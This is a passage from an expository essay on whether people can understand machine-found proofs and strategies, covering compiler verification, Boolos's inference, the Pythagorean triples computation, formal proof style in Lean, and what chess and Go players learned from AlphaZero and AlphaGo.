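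Maurer had a story for the claim that nobody would ever rush to tell a colleague about a verification. A colleague could not explain why a short sorting program always stops. The program compares neighbouring numbers in a list of 100. If a pair is in order, it moves forward one place; if not, it swaps them and moves back one place, except at the start of the list, where it moves forward. Its position *I* therefore wanders up and down. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he saw the answer, and he drove back to share it. Let *U* be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, and consider

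2*U* − *I* + 99

This quantity is never negative, because *I* is at most 99 whenever the program makes a comparison. If a pair is in order, *I* rises by 1 and the quantity falls by 1. If the program swaps a pair, 2*U* falls by 2 because *U* falls by 1, and *I* rises or falls by 1, so the quantity falls by 3 or 1. A whole number that never goes below zero can fall only a finite number of times, so the program must stop.

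In their response, De Millo and colleagues said this supported their argument. They said Maurer could think about those few lines because they were compact and interesting, and that he would never do the same for the report-writing code in an accounting system. They added that there was no objective evidence that verification worked even as well as casual testing. Maurer estimated that verifying a two-page program that writes cheques would cost about $10,000, and agreed that it was not worth it.

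People still disagree about the paper. Lipton (2019) reported in *A Polemical Overreach* that Harry Lewis of Harvard was including it in a collection of 46 classic computer science papers, and that one of Lewis's colleagues had objected to the paper's polemical tone.

### What testing CompCert found

CompCert is a C compiler with a formal proof, checked in Coq, that the main stages of its translation preserve a program's meaning. Researchers could use it to collect the evidence that De Millo and colleagues had found missing. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. The hard part was generating programs with only one correct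 output, since C has 191 kinds of "undefined behaviour", such as the oversized product of 50,000 and 50,000.

Over three years, researchers reported 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, enough to hold up a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on at least one valid program and translated at least one wrongly without warning. One version of GCC produced code that evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

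CompCert had bugs too, and their locations show what the proof left unchecked. Six that produced wrong code were in the early stages of translation, which the proof did not cover. Two more came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The next program in the chain rejected the bad instructions. The proof was valid for the processor as described, just as the Pentium's circuit may have matched a mistaken specification. The developers fixed these problems and extended the proof to cover more of the compiler. By early 2011, about six years of processor time had turned up no wrong code from the latest version. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages of translation, though they had found some there in every other compiler they tested.

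Csmith did not generate programs with text strings or decimal fractions, so the tests covered only part of C. Even so, a verification that almost none of CompCert's users had read protected them better than years of ordinary testing had protected users of GCC and LLVM. De Millo and colleagues were wrong that an unread verification must be worthless, but they were right that the step from what people want to what they specify is informal. The PowerPC mistake was made in that step.

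The tests also provide evidence about the shared faults that limited Hume's clerks and Nicely's two methods. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, and suggested this was because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. Independent proof checkers may have less of this protection, since they must all apply the same logical rules.

The objection about length has also weakened. De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take 2,000 pages, even if it assumed set theory and elementary analysis. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, replied that a checker doesn't have to reduce everything to first principles, because it can use any theorem it has already checked. By then people had completed formal proofs of 30,000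 to 75,000 lines. Asperti and colleagues also thought verification and social processes would work best together, with the machine checking the details and people discussing the ideas.

AI has since reduced the human work that formal proof requires. In his September 2026 post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, John D. Cook cited a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week. Assuming that a research page takes 20 times as long, he calculated that OpenAI's 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow would have needed 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI checked its proof in Lean in 17 hours. Even if Cook's multiplier is far too high, the amount of work involved is no longer a good general argument against formal proof.

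### From understanding programs to understanding proofs

None of this shows that people will understand a proof once a machine has accepted it. CompCert's developers understood their compiler because they designed it and wrote its proof. A closer comparison is a programmer who inherits a large program, a situation that psychologists and computer scientists have studied since the 1980s.

*Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (Letovsky and Soloway, 1986) found that programmers who maintain other people's code can misunderstand it when they rely only on nearby clues. The pieces of a single plan are scattered, so the reason for a line may lie in a distant part of the program. *Understanding in Mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2023) argues that to understand a proof is to reconstruct the plan behind it. If that is right, proofs pose the same difficulty, and a person could check any line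 of the Riemann proof without knowing its purpose.

Forty years later, Stan Letovsky returned to the subject after OpenAI released a large batch of proofs and people complained that they offered no insight. In his doctoral research, he had studied recordings of programmers thinking aloud and built a system that rewrote programs in terms of familiar patterns. For example, a reader who sees a loop that adds up a list and then a division by the list's length can replace several lines with the word "average". In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggested that something similar makes proofs comprehensible. On this view, an important measure is a proof's length when it can draw on a shared library of definitions and theorems. A proof gets shorter if it uses concepts already in the library, or if someone notices a recurring argument in it and names it. An AI system that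 fails to introduce such definitions can make a proof needlessly long and hard to follow.

Simon had illustrated the same idea with an array of 64 letters that he could describe with 35 symbols by naming the recurring blocks. He added that a structure with no repetition is its own simplest description. So whether anyone can shorten a given AI proof depends on how much repetition it contains.

Length is a useful clue to comprehensibility, but not a complete measure of it. In Lean, the first proof about sums of two squares is the single word `ring`. No proof using Gaussian integers could be shorter, but such a proof would explain the result, which `ring` does not. A library also makes a proof easier to follow only for people who already know the library. Everyone else has to learn its concepts one by one, as Smith had to learn the names for his groups of binary digits. Letovsky allows that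 there may be other criteria, and that a comprehensible proof may not be the same as an insightful one.

The comparison with software is weakest on who made the layers and for whom. People designed C, TCP and the instruction set for other people to use. They chose memorable names, wrote manuals, and put boundaries where Parnas's rule suggested. When an interface confused users, they complained and someone improved it. A proof assistant's kernel accepts a badly organised proof as readily as a good one, so an AI system that aims only to get its proof accepted has no comparable reason to organise it for human readers.

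Simon's argument gives some reason to expect layers in AI proofs. A long search without stable intermediate results is nearly hopeless, so a long proof that an AI system has found probably contains lemmas. But a lemma that has forty conditions and is used only once can help the search as much as an elegant one, while giving people very little to remember or use elsewhere. De Millo and colleagues thought mathematicians would probably never discover any important concepts that are not simple. AI systems may now discover such concepts, and people would then have to find out whether simpler ones can replace them.

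## Boolos's inference and the Pythagorean triples: when new concepts shorten a proof

The right concept can turn a proof too long for the universe to hold into one that fits on a page. The logician George Boolos gave the standard example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, restates its five premises and conclusion:

1. For every n, f(n, 1) = s1.
2. For every x, f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x).
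3. For every n and x, f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)).
4. D(1).
5. For every x, if D(x), then D(sx).
6. Therefore, D(f(ssss1, ssss1)).

Here s means "the next number after", so s1 is 2 and ssss1 is 5. D can be any property. By premises 4 and 5, the number 1 has the property, and whenever a number has it, the next number does too. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property. This looks obvious, because f(5, 5) is a whole number and the property passes from 1 to every whole number after it.

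The first three premises define f, which grows extremely fast:

| n | f(n, x) | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 2ˣ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 to the power 2 to the power 2…, with x twos | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | row 3 repeated | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a stack of 65,536 twos |

To get the next entry in a row, take the current entry and look up that position in the row above. So f(4, 3) is f(3, 4), which is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is f(3, 65,536). Even a stack of five twos has 19,729 digits, and f(5, 5) is far larger than f(4, 4).

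In *first-order logic*, the standard system in textbooks, a statement can be about every number but not about every set of numbers. The direct proof uses premise 5 to get from D(1) to D(2), then from D(2) to D(3), and so on up to D(f(5, 5)). Shorter first-order proofs exist, but Boolos estimated that any of them needs at least f(4, 4) symbols. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰, so nobody could write one down.

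*Second-order logic* also allows statements about every set, and the proof takes less than a page in it. The proof uses the concept of an *inductive* set, which contains 1 and contains sx whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive. Call n "good" if f(n, x) is in N for every x in N.

1. The number 1 is good. f(1, 1) is s1, which is in N. If f(1, x) is in N, so is f(1, sx), which is only two places further on. So the values of x for which f(1, x) is in N form an inductive set, and that set must include all of N.
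2. If n is good, so is sn. Again f(sn, 1) is s1. If f(sn, x) is in N, then f(sn, sx) is f(n, f(sn, x)), which is in N because n is good. So these values of x also form an inductive set.
3. Four uses of step 2 show that 5 is good. Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is in N.
4. By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set. So everything in N has the property, including f(5, 5).

The proof never computes f(5, 5), and it uses premise 5 only once. It is short because it uses the concept of belonging to every inductive set, along with a principle called *comprehension*, which guarantees that every condition one can state defines a set. A first-order prover who adds the axioms of set theory can use the same concept, because set theory treats sets as individual objects.

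Boolos thought that because people see at once that the inference is valid, standard first-order logic cannot be a good model of how they recognise that one statement follows from others. Ketland added everyday cases. If 20 people have come and there are only 15 handouts, some will have to share. If 100 people live in 99 houses, at least two share a house. Anyone can see this, and a proof that compares the sizes of two sets takes a few lines. Ketland estimated that a first-order derivation of the houses case that avoids numbers and sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols.

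Finding the concept is harder for some machines than using it. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave Boolos's problem to several automated provers, programs that search for proofs by logical rules. The programs failed without help. When the researchers supplied definitions of "inductive" and of "f(x, y) is in N", several programs found a short proof, including the lemmas that Boolos had worked out. With a single definition that combined the two, one program needed only a few milliseconds. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) still describes a person supplying the definition. However, these provers are not language models, and a language model could easily suggest a concept found in logic textbooks.

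### What lemmas and definitions save

Lemmas shorten proofs for a simpler reason. A prover can prove a lemma once and use it many times. Suppose we want to get from D(1) to D(1,048,577). Premise 5 moves one place at a time, so the direct proof uses it 1,048,576 times. But using it twice proves the lemma that if D(x), then D(x + 2). Using that lemma twice proves another that moves four places, and the twentieth lemma of this kind covers the whole distance, so the proof takes about 40 steps instead of a million. If we then replace each use of a lemma with its proof, the number of steps doubles at each level and we are back to a million.

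The growth can be much worse than doubling. Logicians call the use of a lemma a *cut*. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that every first-order proof can be rewritten without cuts, and in 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that the rewritten proof may be longer by a stack of exponentials, like those in the third row of the table. Benzmüller and colleagues explain that Boolos's inference takes about f(5, 5) steps without cuts. Boolos's own estimate of f(4, 4) symbols is for a system that allows cuts. Lemmas therefore shorten the first-order proof enormously, but it is still too long for anyone to write out.

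Definitions save space in a similar way. Bourbaki, a group of mainly French mathematicians who published under one name, built mathematics up from a few primitive symbols. They suggested that writing out the number 1 would take some tens of thousands of these symbols. Mathias (2002), in *A term of length 4 523 659 424 929*, found that it takes 4,523,659,424,929 symbols, plus 1,179,618,517,981 links to show which symbols belong together. Reading the symbols at one per second would take about 143,000 years.

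The length comes from copying, because Bourbaki had no primitive symbol for "there is". To state that some x meets a condition, they replaced each x in the condition with an expression for a chosen object that meets it, and that expression contains the condition again. If x occurs three times, one copy of the condition becomes four, and ten such layers can produce a million copies.

The logician Robert Solovay calculated the length for Mathias, and also tried a different definition of an ordered pair, Kuratowski's standard one. The number 1 then took about 2.41 × 10⁵⁴ symbols (Solovay 1998). Mathematicians who use ordered pairs would notice no difference, because both definitions guarantee that two pairs are equal exactly when their first members are equal and their second members are equal. That is all anyone needs to know about ordered pairs to use them.

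Macbeth (2024), in *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics*, gives an example from current practice. In 2020 Yury Kudryashov was formalising a theorem in Lean when he noticed that one part of the proof needed only the fact that a function never shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor. He called such functions *antilipschitz* and added a page or two of theory about them to Mathlib. Two years later Daniel Roca González needed the same argument for the Lax–Milgram theorem, a result used to study differential equations. He could cite Kudryashov's lemmas, so a passage that takes about half a page in a textbook became one sentence. Macbeth suspects that mathematicians had worked out this little theory many times before, under many names.

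### Two hundred terabytes of cases

The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple, because 3² + 4² = 5². Can we colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour? By 1980, Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham had asked this question for any finite number of colours, and Graham offered $100 for an answer to the two-colour case. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

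The first half is easy to check, since a computer can test a given colouring in a second. The second half is a claim about every colouring of 7,825 numbers, and the number of possible colourings has 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues used SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a list of yes-or-no conditions or show that there is none. For each triple, they gave the solvers the conditions that at least one of its numbers is red and at least one is blue.

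They first made the problem smaller. If a number belongs to only one triple, its colour can be chosen last to keep that triple from being all one colour, so they removed the triple. Repeating this left 3,745 numbers. Swapping red and blue throughout a valid colouring gives another valid colouring, so they also fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs in the most conditions.

One solver then split the problem into cases by choosing a number and trying it in both colours. Some choices force others. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, 5 must be blue. The solver chose numbers whose colours force many others and stopped at exactly one million cases. Each case fixed the colours of between 12 and 49 chosen numbers. Each was then split again, giving billions of cases in all. A second solver worked through these and recorded failed combinations so that it could rule them out later. With the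 usual rule for choosing numbers, the work would have taken about 300,000 processor hours. Heule adjusted the rule for this problem and cut the time to about 35,000 hours, or two days on 800 processors.

The solvers wrote a proof for each case in a format that a separate program can check step by step. Together, the proofs took up almost 200 terabytes. *Longest maths proof would take 10 billion years to read* (2016) covered the result in the news. Heule and colleagues checked all the proofs and a further proof that the million cases covered every possibility. They also published a 68-gigabyte certificate recording how they split the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proofs in about 13,000 processor hours and check them in another 16,000. Checking this result takes almost as much computing as finding it did, whereas Cole's factors were far quicker to check than to find.

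People still had to confirm that the conditions expressed the right problem. This was easy, because the program that generated them had only 19 lines.

The computation offers a small part of an explanation. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives the same colours to 2,304 of them. Among these, 5,180 and 5,865 are one colour, while 625 and 7,800 are the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can't be either colour. This explains the last step, but the reason those 2,304 colours are forced is somewhere in the cases the computer checked.

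Heule and colleagues called such proofs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and asked whether a readable proof existed. They thought the theorem might hold for every number of colours, but with each number having only proofs like theirs, which grow so fast that no single proof covers every case. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) describes the method as a refined form of brute-force search.

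### Short proofs after ten years

Ten years later, the heap turned out to be unnecessary for the main theorem. In September 2026, two mathematicians each published a new proof that every red-blue colouring of the positive whole numbers contains a Pythagorean triple of one colour. *An elementary proof of the 2-regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Wesley, 2026) takes seven pages and uses no lengthy computation or difficult analysis. *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Leng, 2026) uses a different method, which OpenAI's ChatGPT 6.0 Astra found.

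Leng had first asked the AI model to settle the problem for any finite number of colours. It worked for ten hours without finding a proof or a disproof. Leng then asked for a new proof of the two-colour case and got one, which he rewrote with more help from ChatGPT.

The main idea is easy to follow. Each number is coloured +1 or −1, and a triple's total is the sum of the products of its three pairs of colours. If a triple has both colours, one pair matches and two do not, so the total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If every triple had both colours, the average total over any collection of triples would also be −1. But Leng shows that, for a carefully chosen sequence of collections, the average of each of the three products tends towards a square, which cannot be negative. So the average total cannot stay at −1, and some triple must have a single colour.

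This works because the products involve only two colours at a time. Nikos Frantzikinakis, Bernard Host and others had already developed ways to handle such pairs, whereas nobody understands the corresponding averages of three colours well. Leng's proof is short partly because it cites their theorems, so a reader who does not know them has much more to work through.

The new proofs don't establish everything the old one did. If no colouring works up to 7,825, then none works for all the numbers, but proving the second claim doesn't give the figure 7,825. Leng's proof gives no bound, and the exact figure still comes from the 2016 computation. That figure may have no short explanation. The question for three or more colours is still open, as *Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers* (2026) confirms.

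So the length of the first proof, from 2016, was a poor guide to whether people could understand the theorem. An AI system later helped to show that the theorem is true for a reason people can grasp.

### Limits on shortening

Logicians have proved that some theorems have no short proof in a given system. Kurt Gödel stated one such result in 1936. It concerns a series of increasingly strong systems that starts with arithmetic about numbers, then adds sets of numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. For any two neighbouring systems and any computable function *g*, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than *g*(*l*), where *l* is the length of the shortest proof in the stronger one. Gödel gave no proof, and Samuel Buss published the first publicly known one in 1994, according to an abstract on PhilArchive.

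A self-referring sentence shows how this can happen. Let S be a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, and consider the sentence "This sentence has no proof in S of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If the sentence had such a proof, S could verify that the proof exists and so prove the sentence false, which would make S inconsistent. So the sentence has no such proof, which means it is true. S can still prove it by checking every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirming that none is a proof of the sentence. But if we add the axiom that S is consistent, the argument in this paragraph becomes a short proof.

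There is also no computable formula for how long a proof a theorem of a given length might need. With such a formula, a computer could decide whether a statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all statements.

A third limit comes from counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ strings that are more than ten digits shorter. Each short string can stand for only one long one, so whatever code we use, fewer than one long string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten digits. Smith ran into this limit when he tried to rename groups of binary digits.

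These results refute the abstraction argument if it is meant to cover every theorem in a fixed system. They do not show that the theorems people care about are among the hard cases. Gödel's theorem implies that hard cases exist, and the self-referring sentence was designed to be one. A mathematician who gets stuck can also move to a stronger system, as Boolos did.

The counting argument applies even less directly, because a proof is not a random string. Every theorem that is short to state has a proof with a short description, such as "the first proof of this theorem in alphabetical order among the shortest ones". A computer could find the proof from that description, given enough time. The programs that produced the 200 terabytes are also a very compact description of them. But neither description helps anyone understand the theorem. People need a description that they can unpack with the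 time and memory they have, and the counting argument does not show how many theorems have one.

### Readable steps with long calculations inside

A proof can also be easy to read because its long parts are routine. Macbeth argues that a good formal proof is a short recipe: it has few steps, and each one calls a standard algorithm whose purpose the reader knows. One of her examples is the following lemma, from the classification of repeating wallpaper patterns. If *p*, *q* and *r* are whole numbers with 2 ≤ *p* ≤ *q* ≤ *r* and

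1/*p* + 1/*q* + 1/*r* = 1,

then they are 3, 3, 3 or 2, 4, 4 or 2, 3, 6. The Lean proof establishes that *p* can only be 2 or 3, tells the computer to try each, does the same for *q*, and calculates *r*. A reader can see why this must work without watching it happen.

Sometimes the best method produces a longer proof. The Kochen–Specker theorem, from quantum mechanics, implies that nobody can colour every direction in space red or green so that any three perpendicular directions include exactly one green. Asher Peres proved this with 33 directions, using their symmetry to reduce the problem to a single chain of deductions. In a formal proof from 2005, John Harrison ignored the symmetry. His program picks an uncoloured direction, tries both colours, makes every forced deduction and repeats until each branch reaches a contradiction. This takes more steps than Peres's proof, but Macbeth finds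 the method easier to grasp.

In another example, Macbeth proves a formula for multiplying Chebyshev polynomials, each of which is defined from the previous two. The usual proof is a chain of five equations. The Lean proof instead lists five known equations and uses a standard algorithm, a Gröbner basis computation, to confirm that the formula follows from them. The reader skips the algebra and sees the only real choice in the proof, namely which two earlier cases of the formula to use.

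This is a good answer to the worry that automation always hides the ideas. It works best when the idea lies in what goes into the algorithm, as with the Chebyshev polynomials. When the algorithm tries every case, the recipe gives us reason to believe the answer but may not explain why it is true. The 2016 Pythagorean proof has a recipe much like Harrison's, but most people would still want to know why the limit is 7,825.

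AI systems had not learned this style when Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, compared some of their published Lean proofs with cleaned-up versions. One problem, from a 1987 American school competition, concerns whole numbers *x* and *y* with *y*² + 3*x*²*y*² = 30*x*² + 517. Macbeth's proof uses the fact that *y*² is at most 517, so *y* lies between −22 and 22, and then has Lean check every case. Much of the AI-written material in the examples was irrelevant, because the systems did not use the full strength of the algorithms they called. Macbeth pointed out that their developers had rewarded them only for producing a proof, and described the recipe style as "hard to write but easy to read" for people.

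Deleting unnecessary lines from a proof is now much easier, but it is a different task from finding a concept like "inductive" or an identity like Leng's. Anthropic researchers and Claude cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000 in five days, though Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that the result is still not easy to understand.

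## Chess and Go: what people learned from programs stronger than they are

Chess and Go players have more experience than anyone else of learning from machines they cannot beat. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history. These games are a good test of the abstraction argument because it is easy to find out what a player has learned. A player who has grasped an idea finds better moves even in unfamiliar positions, where a memorised list of moves is no help.

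### Endgame tables: correct moves without reasons

When only a few chess pieces are left, programmers can work out perfect play by exhaustive calculation. They start from checkmate and go backwards:

1. List every position with the chosen pieces, and mark a position as lost if the player to move is checkmated.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
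3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new marks appear. All the remaining positions are draws.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so programmers have to finish the smaller tables first. By 2018 the tables covered all of the roughly 424 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

Ken Thompson, who later described the hidden compiler backdoor, built one of the first endgame tables, for queen against rook. Chess books treated this ending as a routine win for the queen. In 1977 the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet he could win it within 50 moves against Thompson's program, from a position where perfect play takes 31 moves. The program defended in ways no human had tried, and Browne failed. He studied the ending for a few weeks, tried again from a different position, and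 captured the rook on the 50th move.

Since the 1850s, experts had believed that a knight could often hold out against two bishops, but in 1983 another of Thompson's tables showed that the bishops nearly always win. John Nunn, a British grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, spent years studying such tables. His books digested them, in the sense used here, by breaking the wins into stages, picking out key positions and explaining what each side was trying to do.

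Nobody has explained the longest wins in chess endgame tables. In 1991 Lewis Stiller computed an ending in which a rook and knight need 243 moves to force a decisive capture against two knights. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through the moves and thought that a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner. Later tables include wins of more than 500 moves. Anyone can use a table to play these endings perfectly, but the only reason they can give for a move is that the alternatives take longer or don't win. There may be an idea behind these wins that nobody has found, or there may be none short enough to learn.

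### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers, called activations, and uses them to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. A search procedure then tries possible continuations. McGrath and colleagues found many familiar chess concepts in the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

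Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned late. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines from its search. They then looked for the simplest vector *v* (a list of numbers, most of them zero) that satisfied

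*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ > *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

at every step *t*. Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the better and the worse line, and the dot product measures how strongly the activations point in the direction of *v*. Each such vector is a candidate concept. If the same vector also separates good lines from bad ones in other positions, those positions can serve as puzzles for teaching the concept.

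Many candidates were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the concept's puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. It learned much more from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new, they tried to rebuild its vector from patterns in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's patterns fitted it better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates survived both stages. Many of the rejected vectors were not new ideas, so this figure is not the share of AlphaZero's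 ideas that people could learn.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in an experiment. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

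| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues put the standard error, which measures how far chance might shift this average, at 0.12. That looks too small, because with eight concepts up and two down, the standard error can't be less than about 0.3. Even so, chance alone would rarely produce such a large gain.

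A bigger problem is that the experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions. The four grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, but thought players this strong would look for such moves anyway.

One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, where a black pawn advanced one square to attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance was the only difference, and it weakened the king's shelter. A few moves later, White could come out ahead by giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would have lost without the pawn's advance.

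The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards. The researchers said the concept seemed to involve using short-term threats for long-term aims, but they could not say exactly what its examples had in common. The grandmaster had apparently gained some ability to reuse an idea that nobody could yet put into words. This goes beyond memorizing moves, since the later puzzles were new, but it falls short of full understanding.

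### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

After losing to AlphaGo in 2017, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). Professional players have since had years to study such programs, and their game records provide far more data than four grandmasters could.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the choice of KataGo, a strong Go program, simulating 10,000 continuations for each. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that the quality of human moves stayed about level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) also found an improvement when they studied 750,990 moves by 1,242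 professionals.

Players improved once they could analyse their own positions with a program. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of the research, dates the improvement to early 2017, when a free program came out, rather than to AlphaGo's win the year before. Move quality rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off, and younger players gained the most. The review also describes a natural experiment in which players in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but the comparison makes it more likely that AI caused the improvement.

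It is harder to establish whether players learned ideas or copied moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that human play has come to resemble the programs' because people copy their solutions and pass them on. Minkyu Shin and colleagues looked for moves that nobody had played before in the same sequence. Before AlphaGo, these new moves were worse on average than familiar ones. Afterwards they were better, and players introduced them earlier in the game. A player could still have copied a move from a program even if it was new to the records, but the researchers estimated the effect of memorisation and found that it could not explain all of the improvement.

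Michelle Kim's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026) found that even top players don't understand all of the programs' moves. One player said the program seemed to be thinking "in a higher dimension". Lee Sedol objected that copying the programs' moves, as if from an answer key, is no longer art.

Programs are still far stronger than people. No human has had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, above 3,900, and one version of AlphaGo reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against that version.

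In July 2026 the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He had prepared for a month, but *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* (Son) reported that one unusual early move made his preparation useless. Shin thought the move was a slight mistake, yet he never got the kind of game he wanted, and lost.

Shin won the second game. KataGo opened with a sequence that players have learned from AI programs, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. He had planned to avoid fighting, but he later cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two, which was not part of any memorised sequence, and won the battle that followed. He also won the third game. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike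 back* (2026), the commentator Park Jung-sang thought that without ten years of training with AI, humans would have struggled even with three handicap stones. Shin had said before the match that people cannot beat AI on even terms.

### Whether people can understand anything understandable

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that any mind can. One argument for this starts from Alan Turing's discovery in the 1930s that a simple machine, given enough memory, can carry out any computation that any computer can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do whatever Turing's machine does. If thinking is a kind of computation, an AI system can differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with technology. A working memory of four items would then slow people down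 but wouldn't permanently prevent them from understanding anything.

Carrying out every step of a computation is different from understanding it. In John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for manipulating symbols and produces perfect answers to questions in Chinese, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Similarly, someone who worked through AlphaZero's arithmetic by hand would eventually arrive at a strange bishop move without knowing what it was for. It would also take far too long. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32,000 years to do what a chip performing a trillion operations a second does in one second.

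Rather than insist that the man in the room understands Chinese, Deutsch does better to reply that people don't need to run another mind's program, because they can create, criticise and improve their own explanations, and nobody knows of a limit to this process. But Turing's result no longer supports the claim in this form, because it guarantees that a person can follow any program but not that they can find a good explanation. Support for the claim has to come from the record of human success, which is impressive but covers only the problems that people have solved.

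In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view, that some truths are beyond human understanding. A kind of mind is *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys are closed to electrons, and McGinn thought people were closed to whatever connects the brain with consciousness. Deutsch considers belief in truths beyond human understanding no better than belief in the supernatural. McGinn can answer that monkeys' inability to understand electrons doesn't make electrons supernatural.

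Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys can't even ask about electrons, whereas people can ask about consciousness. That is a real difference, but we might understand a question and still be unable to understand the answer. And if some concepts were completely out of our reach, we might never think of questions about them.

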